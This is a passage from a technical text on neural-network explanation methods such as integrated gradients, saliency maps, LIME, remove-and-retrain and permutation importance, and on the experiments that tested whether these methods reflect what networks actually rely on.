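The network's explanations could also differ most from the equations' explanations where its forecasts were best. The gradients may still have described the network correctly, because two functions can have nearly the same values and very different slopes. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x) to a function never changes its value by more than 0.001, but can change its slope by as much as 10. So a network can forecast accurately and still respond to small changes differently from the weather.

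### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, which for a black baseline means gradually brightening the photograph. The credit of input i is

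(x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The integral is the average derivative along the path. In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points.

For f = min(x, 1) with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 1/2, so the credit is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is how much f falls when x changes from 2 to 0. In general, the credits of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. An input that never affects the output gets zero credit, because its derivative is zero everywhere.

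The baseline determines which change the credits measure. In the same example, a baseline of 1 gives a credit of 0 and a baseline of −1 gives a credit of 2. All three credits are correct, since each measures the effect of a different intervention on x.

Choosing a baseline is harder for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with no signal and a score near zero, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so with a black baseline a perfectly black pixel always gets zero. If a network recognizes a black cat on snow by its fur, the perfectly black pixels get no credit, however much the network relies on them. A white baseline allows those pixels to get credit but always gives zero to pure white pixels, such as those in the snow.

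*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests integrated gradients with three baselines, using the same network and the same 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. On a benchmark where higher scores are better, the method scored 0.16 with an image of zeros, 0.27 with the average color and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which reduces the dependence on any one baseline by averaging over many, typically drawn from the data. Someone still has to choose the distribution of baselines.

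Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that one input's credit depends on the values of the others. They take f = a × b with a baseline of 2 for both inputs. When a = 3 and b = 5, a gets a credit of about 3.5. When a = 3 and b = 100, it gets about 51. They consider this misleading because the difference between the two cases is entirely due to b. But the credits compare each case with the baseline, not with each other. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so a's individual effect depends on b.Yielding a single figure for a requires averaging over the values of b, as their method does.

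A network can depend on an input that gets zero credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. x1 is smaller all along the path from the baseline to the inputs, so it gets the full credit of 1 and x2 gets 0. But setting x2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values with the same baseline give each input 1/2.

### Changing the scores but not the predictions

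Simonyan and colleagues differentiate a class's score, not its probability. When they generated images to show what a class looks like to a network, they found that maximizing the probability worked less well, since the probability of "dog" can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. But what the classifier predicts depends only on the differences between the scores. The softmax function turns the scores f_1, f_2 and so on into probabilities:

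p_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + …]

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding the same function of the input, g(x), to every score. This multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels from the fraction. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of every score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

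Here is an invented example with two pixels and two classes, where σ is the logistic function:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "cat" | 2·x1 | 2·x1 + 5·x2 |
| Score for "dog" | 0 | 5·x2 |
| Probability of "cat" | σ(2·x1) | σ(2·x1) |
| Derivatives of the "cat" score | 2 and 0 | 2 and 5 |

In network B's map, x2 is the brightest pixel. The map is right about the "cat" score, which does rise with x2. But the "dog" score rises equally, so overwriting x2 never changes a probability or a decision. The "cat" score is therefore the wrong output to map when explaining the classification.

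Differentiating the logarithm of the probability removes this problem:

gradient of log p_i = gradient of f_i − Σ_j p_j × (gradient of f_j)

The probabilities p_j add up to 1, so the gradient of g cancels, and the derivative with respect to x2 is now 0 for both networks. But when a classifier gives class i a probability close to 1, log p_i is close to its maximum of 0, and its gradient is also close to zero. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random variation from training can then dominate the map.

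Their argument shows that a network could have misleading score gradients, not that ordinary training produces them. Still, accurate predictions don't guarantee informative maps, since networks A and B are equally accurate on any data.

### Why some maps look clear

Many maps show a recognizable outline of the object, which is puzzling if score gradients can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's scores contain an implicit model of what images in each class look like. If the classes are equally common, one can read exp(f_i(x)), up to a constant, as the probability of the image x among images of class i. The gradient of the "dog" score then shows which changes would make the photograph more typical of dog pictures. Adding g to every score changes this implicit model but not the probabilities of the labels. On this hypothesis, a map looks like a dog because the implicit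 model resembles the real distribution of dog pictures. It could resemble that distribution even in details that don't affect the classification.

To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They gave one network extra training to bring its implicit model closer to the data, and gave another extra training to push its implicit model further away. The first produced clearer maps than an ordinary network, and the second produced the noisiest maps of the three. The extra training that made the maps clearer also lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%.

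They also used the maps to choose the least important pixels, replaced these with the image's average value and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the pictures. It classified them more accurately when the pixels were chosen using maps from the network with the better implicit model than when they were chosen using its own maps. A map calculated from one network contains no information about the weights of another, so this result suggests that clear maps partly show which regions of a picture are informative for classifiers in general.

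The evidence supports a link between the implicit model and clear maps, but other explanations remain possible. Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why penalizing large gradients during training also made maps clearer, or why ordinary training would produce a good implicit model. They advise against using score gradients to interpret classifiers.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) revised the hypothesis. They argue that maps look clear when a network is more sensitive to changes that keep a picture realistic than to changes that make it unrealistic. They also argue that the gradients follow only the parts of the picture that carry information about the label. They compared networks' gradients with those implied by diffusion models, which generate images. The resemblance was greatest for networks with a moderate amount of training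 against disturbances. With more such training, both the resemblance and the networks' accuracy declined.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the map goes dark because adversarial training makes the network insensitive to most pixels, an explanation that doesn't need an implicit model. Adversarial training uses pictures altered slightly to mislead the network, typically by at most ε per pixel. For a linear score, the worst such alteration changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training against it penalizes that sum, which drives many weights to zero, as in a lasso. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of many examples, many units and a vanishing ε.

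If a network is sensitive to pixels scattered all over a photograph, a correct map of its sensitivity will look noisy, so a clear map is not necessarily more correct than a noisy one.

### Fitting a simple model to altered inputs

Another way to explain one output is to approximate the network with a simpler model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, grays out random sets of patches, and runs the network on each altered picture. It then uses a lasso to pick a small number of patches, for example ten, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which of those patches remain. Pictures closer to the original count for more in the fit. The explanation consists of the weights that the linear model gives the patches.

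Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticize this approach because regression finds correlations rather than causes. This objection is sound for a simple model fitted to records of inputs and outputs. For example, if f = x1 and x2 always equals x1, a regression could put all the weight on x2, which f does not use. With a slight penalty on the squares of the weights, it will give each input about half the weight.

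LIME gets its data from an experiment. It removes inputs at random, so it also runs the network with x1 present and x2 removed, and with x2 present and x1 removed. Only weights of 1 and 0 fit all the results. Because the removals are random, correlations in these data do reflect effects.

This advantage depends on how the program alters the inputs. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists dozens of variants, including one that draws its samples from a generative model of the data. Sampling this way may avoid unnatural inputs, but if the samples keep the correlations in the data, the fitted model can again assign weight to a copied input that the network doesn't use.

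The size of the alterations matters too. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes LIME as close to taking a gradient, but with fewer nonzero weights. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME, like a gradient, can miss an input if all the samples lie in a flat region. Removing whole patches makes this less likely. In the alarm example, changing one reading has no effect when both are high. But LIME can also test removing both, so if it tests all four combinations and counts them equally, it gives each input a weight of 1/2.

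For the exclusive-or of two bits, the same procedure gives both inputs a weight of zero, because no linear model describes that function well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest reporting how closely the simple model matches the network on the altered inputs. Here, a poor match would reveal the failure. Patches can also be the wrong units to remove. Removing them will not show that a classifier labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tone.

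### From bright pixels to objects

A gradient map shows how sensitive a score is to each pixel, but viewers usually conclude that the network used the object under the bright pixels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* defines the map correctly and then describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at". Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect such pixels to correspond to the object's location. They used their maps, together with a program that groups pixels by color, to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training had included the objects' positions. This is a good result for a network trained only on labels, and it shows that bright pixels often lie on or near the object. But it doesn't show which property of the object, if any, affected the score.

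Even the location a saliency map highlights can mislead. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli found maps that highlighted a part of the image known to carry no information about its label.

The object and the pixels are separate variables:

objects in the scene → pixel values → score

A gradient describes changes to one pixel value at a time, rather than changes to the scene. Removing a boat from the scene would change thousands of pixels together, and by large amounts. If the network were linear, one could predict the effect on the score by multiplying each pixel's derivative by the change in that pixel and adding the results. The map isn't enough for this calculation, because it omits the signs of the derivatives and doesn't show what would be behind the boat. The network is also not linear, so the derivatives at the original photograph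 may not apply to one without the boat.

Suppose a network labels a picture "boat" whenever it finds a white shape directly above blue. Its saliency map for a photograph of a white boat would be bright along the waterline, and a viewer would probably conclude that the network had recognized the hull. But the network would still label the picture "boat" if a swan replaced the boat. The viewer cannot use the map to tell this network from one that recognizes hulls, because the map only describes the effects of changes too small to turn the boat into anything else. Telling them apart requires changing the object and running the network again, although editing the picture can introduce other changes.

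LIME makes larger changes to the image than a gradient does, but the patches it highlights still don't show that the classifier uses what they depict. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number of students who mentioned snow as something the classifier might use rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

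The students were right to distrust the classifier, but "snow" was their interpretation of the highlighted patches. On 60 further pictures, the classifier had predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or just a light background at the bottom. A classifier that detects snow and one that detects any pale ground could produce the same highlighted patches for a husky in the snow. Replacing the snow with pale sand would distinguish the two.

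## Experiments that tested saliency maps

Nobody can tell by looking whether a saliency map is right, because for most networks the correct map is unknown. Researchers have therefore tested the maps by changing the network, its training data or the scene in the picture, and checking whether the maps changed as they should. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022. Work from 2026 still relies on them, though it interprets some of their results differently.

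### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that destroying what a network has learned should change its maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drew the map for the same picture after each step. In a second test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

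Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It produces crisp pictures by setting negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their credit stayed similar. But the signs of the credits were scrambled, and when the ranking included them, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers.

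The outline remains visible because, with a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient. If the gradient is random, the result is a noisy copy of the image, so a white digit on a black background still stands out.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. They explained why this can happen in a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which units around that pixel are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the network is untrained.

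Passing these tests is weak evidence for a method. A program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass both tests because it would draw a different map for every network, but its maps would be noise. The paper presents the tests as a minimum requirement rather than an overall judgment of existing methods.

Whether a saliency map fails the test can also depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) repeated the weight test on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. After randomization, the network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means the same pattern. But the top tenth of the patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight different places. *Playing the network backward*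 (2026) avoids SSIM, one of the measures used in 2018, because Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that similarity scores can stay deceptively high after randomization.

Summaries of the 2018 results sometimes omit details. A table in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists integrated gradients as passing both tests and cites the 2018 paper, where the result was mixed.

### Does the choice of task decide the result?

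A map may also stay the same for a good reason. In an MNIST picture, the digit is the only object. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may do so too, because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that tasks of this kind had distorted the original results. They drew a causal graph:

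task → network → map

task → picture → map

The task determines what the trained network has learned and also which pictures the researchers use to test it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore treat the task as a confounder, with the back-door path network ← task → picture → map, and adjust for it. For a picture x, the effect of training on the map is

Σ_t [map(x, network trained on task t) − map(x, random network)] × p(t|x)

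Adebayo and colleagues had included only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a trained network's map should look different from a random network's:

- They erased the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
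- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation passed when tested on these tasks. In the first task, its map for a whole digit differed clearly between the network trained to spot cut digits and a random network. In the second, its maps highlighted the added shape for one network and the digit for the other. In the third, they highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, while a random network's maps highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients did equally well on the second and third tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. They still accept that a map must depend on the network, but suspect this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

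Their evidence consists of example maps that they compared by eye, a kind of comparison Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. "Confounder" is also not quite the right word, because Adebayo and colleagues set the weights themselves and compared maps of the same picture. Fixing the picture blocks the back-door path, which runs through it, so their comparison did measure the effect of randomizing the weights for the tasks they used. The new experiments show that this effect is small for some tasks and large for others. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) draws roughly this conclusion. A failed test shows that the network's architecture is enough to produce a plausible map for some combinations of method and task, not that the method ignores the weights in general.

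### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test a saliency map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. But the altered pictures are unlike those the network was trained on, and that difference alone can cause errors. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average color. The accuracy of a network trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

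They therefore proposed a procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and draw a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average color. Make separate versions of the data with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version.
4. Measure their accuracy on test pictures altered in the same way. The lower the accuracy, the better the map's score.

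Hooker and colleagues applied this test to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each version of the data. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute maps for many noisy copies of a picture, then one averages the squares of the maps and the other takes their variance.

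These scores do not measure reliance, because the network in step 4 is not the network that the maps describe. In the example where f = x1 and x2 always equals x1, the correct map ranks x1 first. If someone removes x1 and retrains, the new network learns to use x2 and is just as accurate, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. Zhou, Booth and colleagues raise this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, but reply that accuracy will drop sharply once all the copies are gone. That drop would show that the data contained copies, but not which one the original network used.

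Retraining measures how well the remaining pixels predict the label for a network that is free to use them in any way. This is a fact about the data, and a map can score well on it without containing any information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses a trained network:

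| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after removing scattered random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbors, but it can't do this for a whole missing object, such as a bird. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps whose bright pixels form large patches. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant of the procedure. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so some of those two methods' advantage may have come from the shape of the patches.

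### Gradients that highlight an irrelevant block

Shah and colleagues adapted the procedure to test whether pixels with large gradients are more informative than pixels with small ones. They trained one network on pictures that showed only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on pictures that showed only an equal number of pixels with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. When the gradients came from ordinary convolutional networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 or a ten-class version of ImageNet, the network trained on the pixels with the smallest gradients was more accurate whenever the pictures kept less than 40% of their pixels. When the gradients came from adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative on all four datasets in the study.

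This comparison also uses retrained networks, so it concerns where the information about the label lies. To test reliance more directly, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other always contains the same pattern of lines. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and setting every pixel of the line pattern to zero left almost all their predictions unchanged. But the gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the researchers trained networks on pictures that always had the digit on top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

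Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one picture highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures. A simplified version of the data shows how it arises. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and all the others are 0. The label is the sign of the nonzero input. A network that adds up the first five inputs is always right, and its derivative with respect to each of them is 1, although only one carries the signal in each example. Shah and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer can also have equally large gradients at every position where the signal could have been.

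These gradients do reflect what the networks rely on. The simplified network relies on all five inputs, since changing any of them changes its output. A BlockMNIST network has to respond to digits in both positions, so its score is sensitive to pixels in both. But it is a mistake to read the map as showing which pixels decided a particular case, because a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes.

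### Changing the state of a game

Researchers also use saliency maps to explain agents, in this case networks that learn by trial and error to play video games from the screen pixels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

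Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind on agents they had trained. They changed the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen, because editing pixels directly could have produced screens that the game would never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and their saliency maps can be bright around the tunnel. A popular explanation is that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, and the tunnel with them. If the map had marked the tunnel itself, the bright area should have moved too. Instead, the bright area became fainter when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims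 at tunnels. The agent may still aim at them, because the experiment measured only the map and not where the ball went.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright in the maps as the player's figure. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, so it did rely on the score. But the brightness of the score in the maps followed nearly the same course each time. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was at most 0.27, and statistically significant for only one of the four alterations. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which alterations would harm performance most.

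The third claim came from watching the maps during play, when enemies close to the player seemed brighter. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations between brightness and distance were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another, which was enough on its own to cast doubt on the claim. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on their brightness.

The experiments cover one type of agent and two games, so they don't refute claims about other agents. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

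### A photographer's mark

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an image classifier whose classes included horses and cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's score among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the pixels. The maps highlighted a photographer's mark in the corner of some horse pictures, and the mark was more common in horse pictures than in others.

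*Feature salience* describes how two observations combined into a persuasive account of what saliency maps can reveal. A mark in the pictures correlated with the label "horse", and the maps highlighted that mark. These observations don't establish that the classifier relied on the mark, because it could correlate with the label without affecting the classifier, and the maps might have highlighted it for other reasons. The decisive evidence came when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the mark onto a photograph of a car and the classifier labeled it a horse.

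### Planting a cue on purpose

Researchers can create such cases deliberately by adding a mark to the training pictures of one class and checking whether the maps reveal it. But a network may ignore the mark if it can recognize the objects without it. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier test that used pictures of dogs and birds on backgrounds that also indicated the class. A network could do well using only the animals or only the backgrounds, so nobody could say which a correct map should highlight.

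In one experiment, researchers took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Only the alteration predicted the label, so a network with nearly perfect accuracy had to rely on it. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. A correct saliency map for these 70 should put nearly all its credit on the altered region, but none of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting 69% of the credit there on average. A random map would have put 40% there, because the altered regions covered 40% of the picture.

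In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured what networks relied on by changing their inputs. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and added a hospital's tag to all the training X-rays of children before puberty. They then pasted the tag onto X-rays that a network had placed in other age groups and counted how often its answer changed to "before puberty". They counted a network as relying on the tag if this happened more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used networks whose answers changed less than 10% of the time.

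The next step was to measure how closely the maps of tagged X-rays resembled an ideal map with nothing highlighted except the tag. The scale is SSIM, where 1 means identical:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that rely on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Networks that ignore it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture. The maps highlighted the tag whether the network relied on it or ignored it, though somewhat less if the network ignored it. In a similar experiment with dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the ideal map better for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for those that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. The maps can also miss a cue that the network uses. When the planted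 cue was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, even when participants had been warned about such cues. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen in advance affects the output.

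*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations do contain significant information about whether a network relies on a cue that nobody knows about in advance. Both findings can be true, because the maps of two networks may differ systematically even if a viewer cannot tell which difference matters.

In 2026, *Feature salience* tested the story of the photographer's mark in a controlled experiment with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The researchers trained networks on each version and measured how often the networks ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. For networks trained on the first version, this rate fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs,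 so these networks had relied on the watermark.

The maps hardly reflected this. For all three groups of networks, the five methods gave the watermarked area about twice as much importance as the average area. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in both classes during training explained at most 3%.

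The researchers then reversed the code for brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures' content stayed the same, and the networks' accuracy barely changed. But three of the five methods, including integrated gradients, now mostly assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without it. These three methods roughly multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, which explains this result and also why outlines survived in the maps of randomized networks.

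*Feature salience* concludes that the maps mainly reflect striking features of the test picture. Its evidence is strong if a correct map should highlight only what is associated with the label, but weaker if the map is meant to show what the network relies on. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training scored 90% on clean pictures, 87% when half the pictures of each class had a watermark, and 85% when it appeared mostly on dogs. The watermark therefore affected these networks' outputs too, so a map that highlights it is not necessarily wrong. To test whether the maps track reliance, one could run each network on the same picture with and without the watermark, and compare the change in output with the importance the map gives the watermark.

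## Changing the inputs: what it shows and where it misleads

To compare a network's outputs on a picture with and without a watermark, a researcher has to decide what to replace the watermark with and what else to let change. There are several ways to change an input, and they test different things.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
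| Blanking | One region or field takes a fixed value, such as gray or zero | The rest of the case | How this case's output differs from the output with that fixed value |
| Swapping | One value comes from another case | The rest of the case | Whether the difference between the two cases in this input affects the output |
| Permuting a column | Cases trade their values of one input at random | All other inputs | How much accuracy depends on each case having its own value |
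| Editing with a generative model | One attribute of a picture, such as hair color | Ideally, everything else in the picture | How the attribute affects the output |
| Rewriting a prompt | One detail of a text | Ideally, the rest of the text | How the detail affects a language model's answers |

Blanking an input replaces its value with another, because the network always receives some value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists common replacements, including zeros, the population average, a blurred picture and a paraphrased sentence. A replacement can have a meaning of its own, as in the diabetes network, where a 0 in the carbohydrate field stands for a skipped breakfast.

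Swapping avoids invented values. Swapping in values from one donor case helps explain why that case and the original got different outputs, and averaging over many donors gives the interventional average. When several inputs change at once, the new values can all come from one donor or each from a different one, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list these as separate definitions. In the boiler example, the gauge and thermometer values agree nine times out of ten when they come from the same donor, but only half the time when they come from two random donors.

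Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures errors instead of outputs:

importance of x_j = Σ [loss with x_j shuffled − loss with the original x_j]

The sum runs over all cases, and the loss measures how far a prediction is from the target, for example by the squared difference. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the average result over all shuffles is 2b² × Σ(x_j − average)², where b is the input's weight. The formula has no term for correlations with other inputs.

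Permutation importance can miss an input that a network relies on, because it measures changes in error. Suppose the target is x1, and a badly trained network computes x1 + x2, where x2 is unrelated noise. The squared error in each case is x2². Shuffling x2 moves these errors from one case to another, so their sum stays the same and the importance of x2 is zero, even though the network's output changes in nearly every case.

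### Inputs that cannot occur

Kumar and colleagues consider a model with three inputs, where the third is the product of the other two (x3 = x1·x2). If x1 is 2 and x2 is 3, then x3 is 6. Changing x3 to 5 without changing x1 or x2 creates an input that cannot occur.

A network's response to an input that cannot occur can be almost anything. Suppose we add k·(x3 − x1·x2) to the output of any network, where k is a fixed number. The bracket is zero for every input that can occur, so the new network gives the same outputs as the old one on all of them. But lowering x3 alone from 6 to 5 lowers the output by an extra k. Real data cannot determine k, so two networks that are equally good at their task can have very different measured effects of x3.

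Hooker and Mentch argue that this problem affects permutation importance whenever inputs are correlated. In their example, a model receives a person's sex and whether the person is pregnant, and shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

They tested the problem in a simulation with ten inputs, each between 0 and 1. The target was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and small neural networks. They then gave the first two inputs a correlation of 0.9. For the forests and neural networks, these two ranked above the other three inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear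 models.

A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The target is x1 plus noise, x2 has no effect on it, and the two inputs are again highly correlated. On a plot of x1 against x2, the 200 training cases lie close to the diagonal, leaving two corners almost empty. Each tree in a random forest predicts the average target of the training cases that fall in the same rectangle as the new input. In an empty corner, that rectangle extends to the nearest training cases, which may lie in the direction of x1 or of x2, so the forest's predictions there vary with both inputs. Shuffling x2 moves many cases into these corners, which makes x2 appear important. Neural networks' predictions in the empty corners instead vary widely from one trained network to another.

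The permutation scores were arguably right about the forests. A forest whose predictions vary with x2 in the empty corners does rely on x2, although the target does not. Hooker and Mentch judged the scores by the weights that generated the target, which describe the simulated world rather than the forests. Rozenfeld gives a similar defense of setting an input without regard to the others. He considers the method causally sound and blames the trouble on sparse data and poor extrapolation, practical problems that people can often partly fix.

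The reply is correct, since the response to an impossible input is still a fact about the function. How much that fact matters depends on which inputs the network will receive. A clerk can tick the wrong box and record a man as pregnant, or a broken gauge can disagree with a working thermometer, and engineers should want to know what the network does then. But the same fact can mislead someone who wants to explain decisions about real cases. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on a protected trait in real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

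The usual fix is to draw an input's new values only from those that fit the other inputs. This keeps the cases realistic but makes the changes smaller. For a linear model, the variance of x_j given the other inputs replaces its full variance in the importance formula. If two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the original. If x3 = x1·x2, the other inputs determine x3 completely, so this method would give x3 an importance of zero even for a network that computes f = x3 and ignores x1 and x2.

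Another repair is to drop or shuffle the input, train a new model and compare its accuracy with the original's. Hooker and Mentch found that several versions of this approach ranked inputs in the same order as the realistic-values method. On records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high in ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining, presumably because other inputs carry much of the same information. Like the remove-and-retrain test for saliency maps, this approach shows what a new model can do without an input, not what the original uses.

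For a network that is already trained, a more modest precaution is to change an input only as far as the data support. Hooker and Mentch plot how the output for a single case changes with one input, and mark the part of the curve that is plausible for that case. They warn against averaging only these parts over all cases. Different cases contribute at different values of the plotted input, so the average may show effects of another input as if they were effects of the plotted one.

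### Redundant inputs

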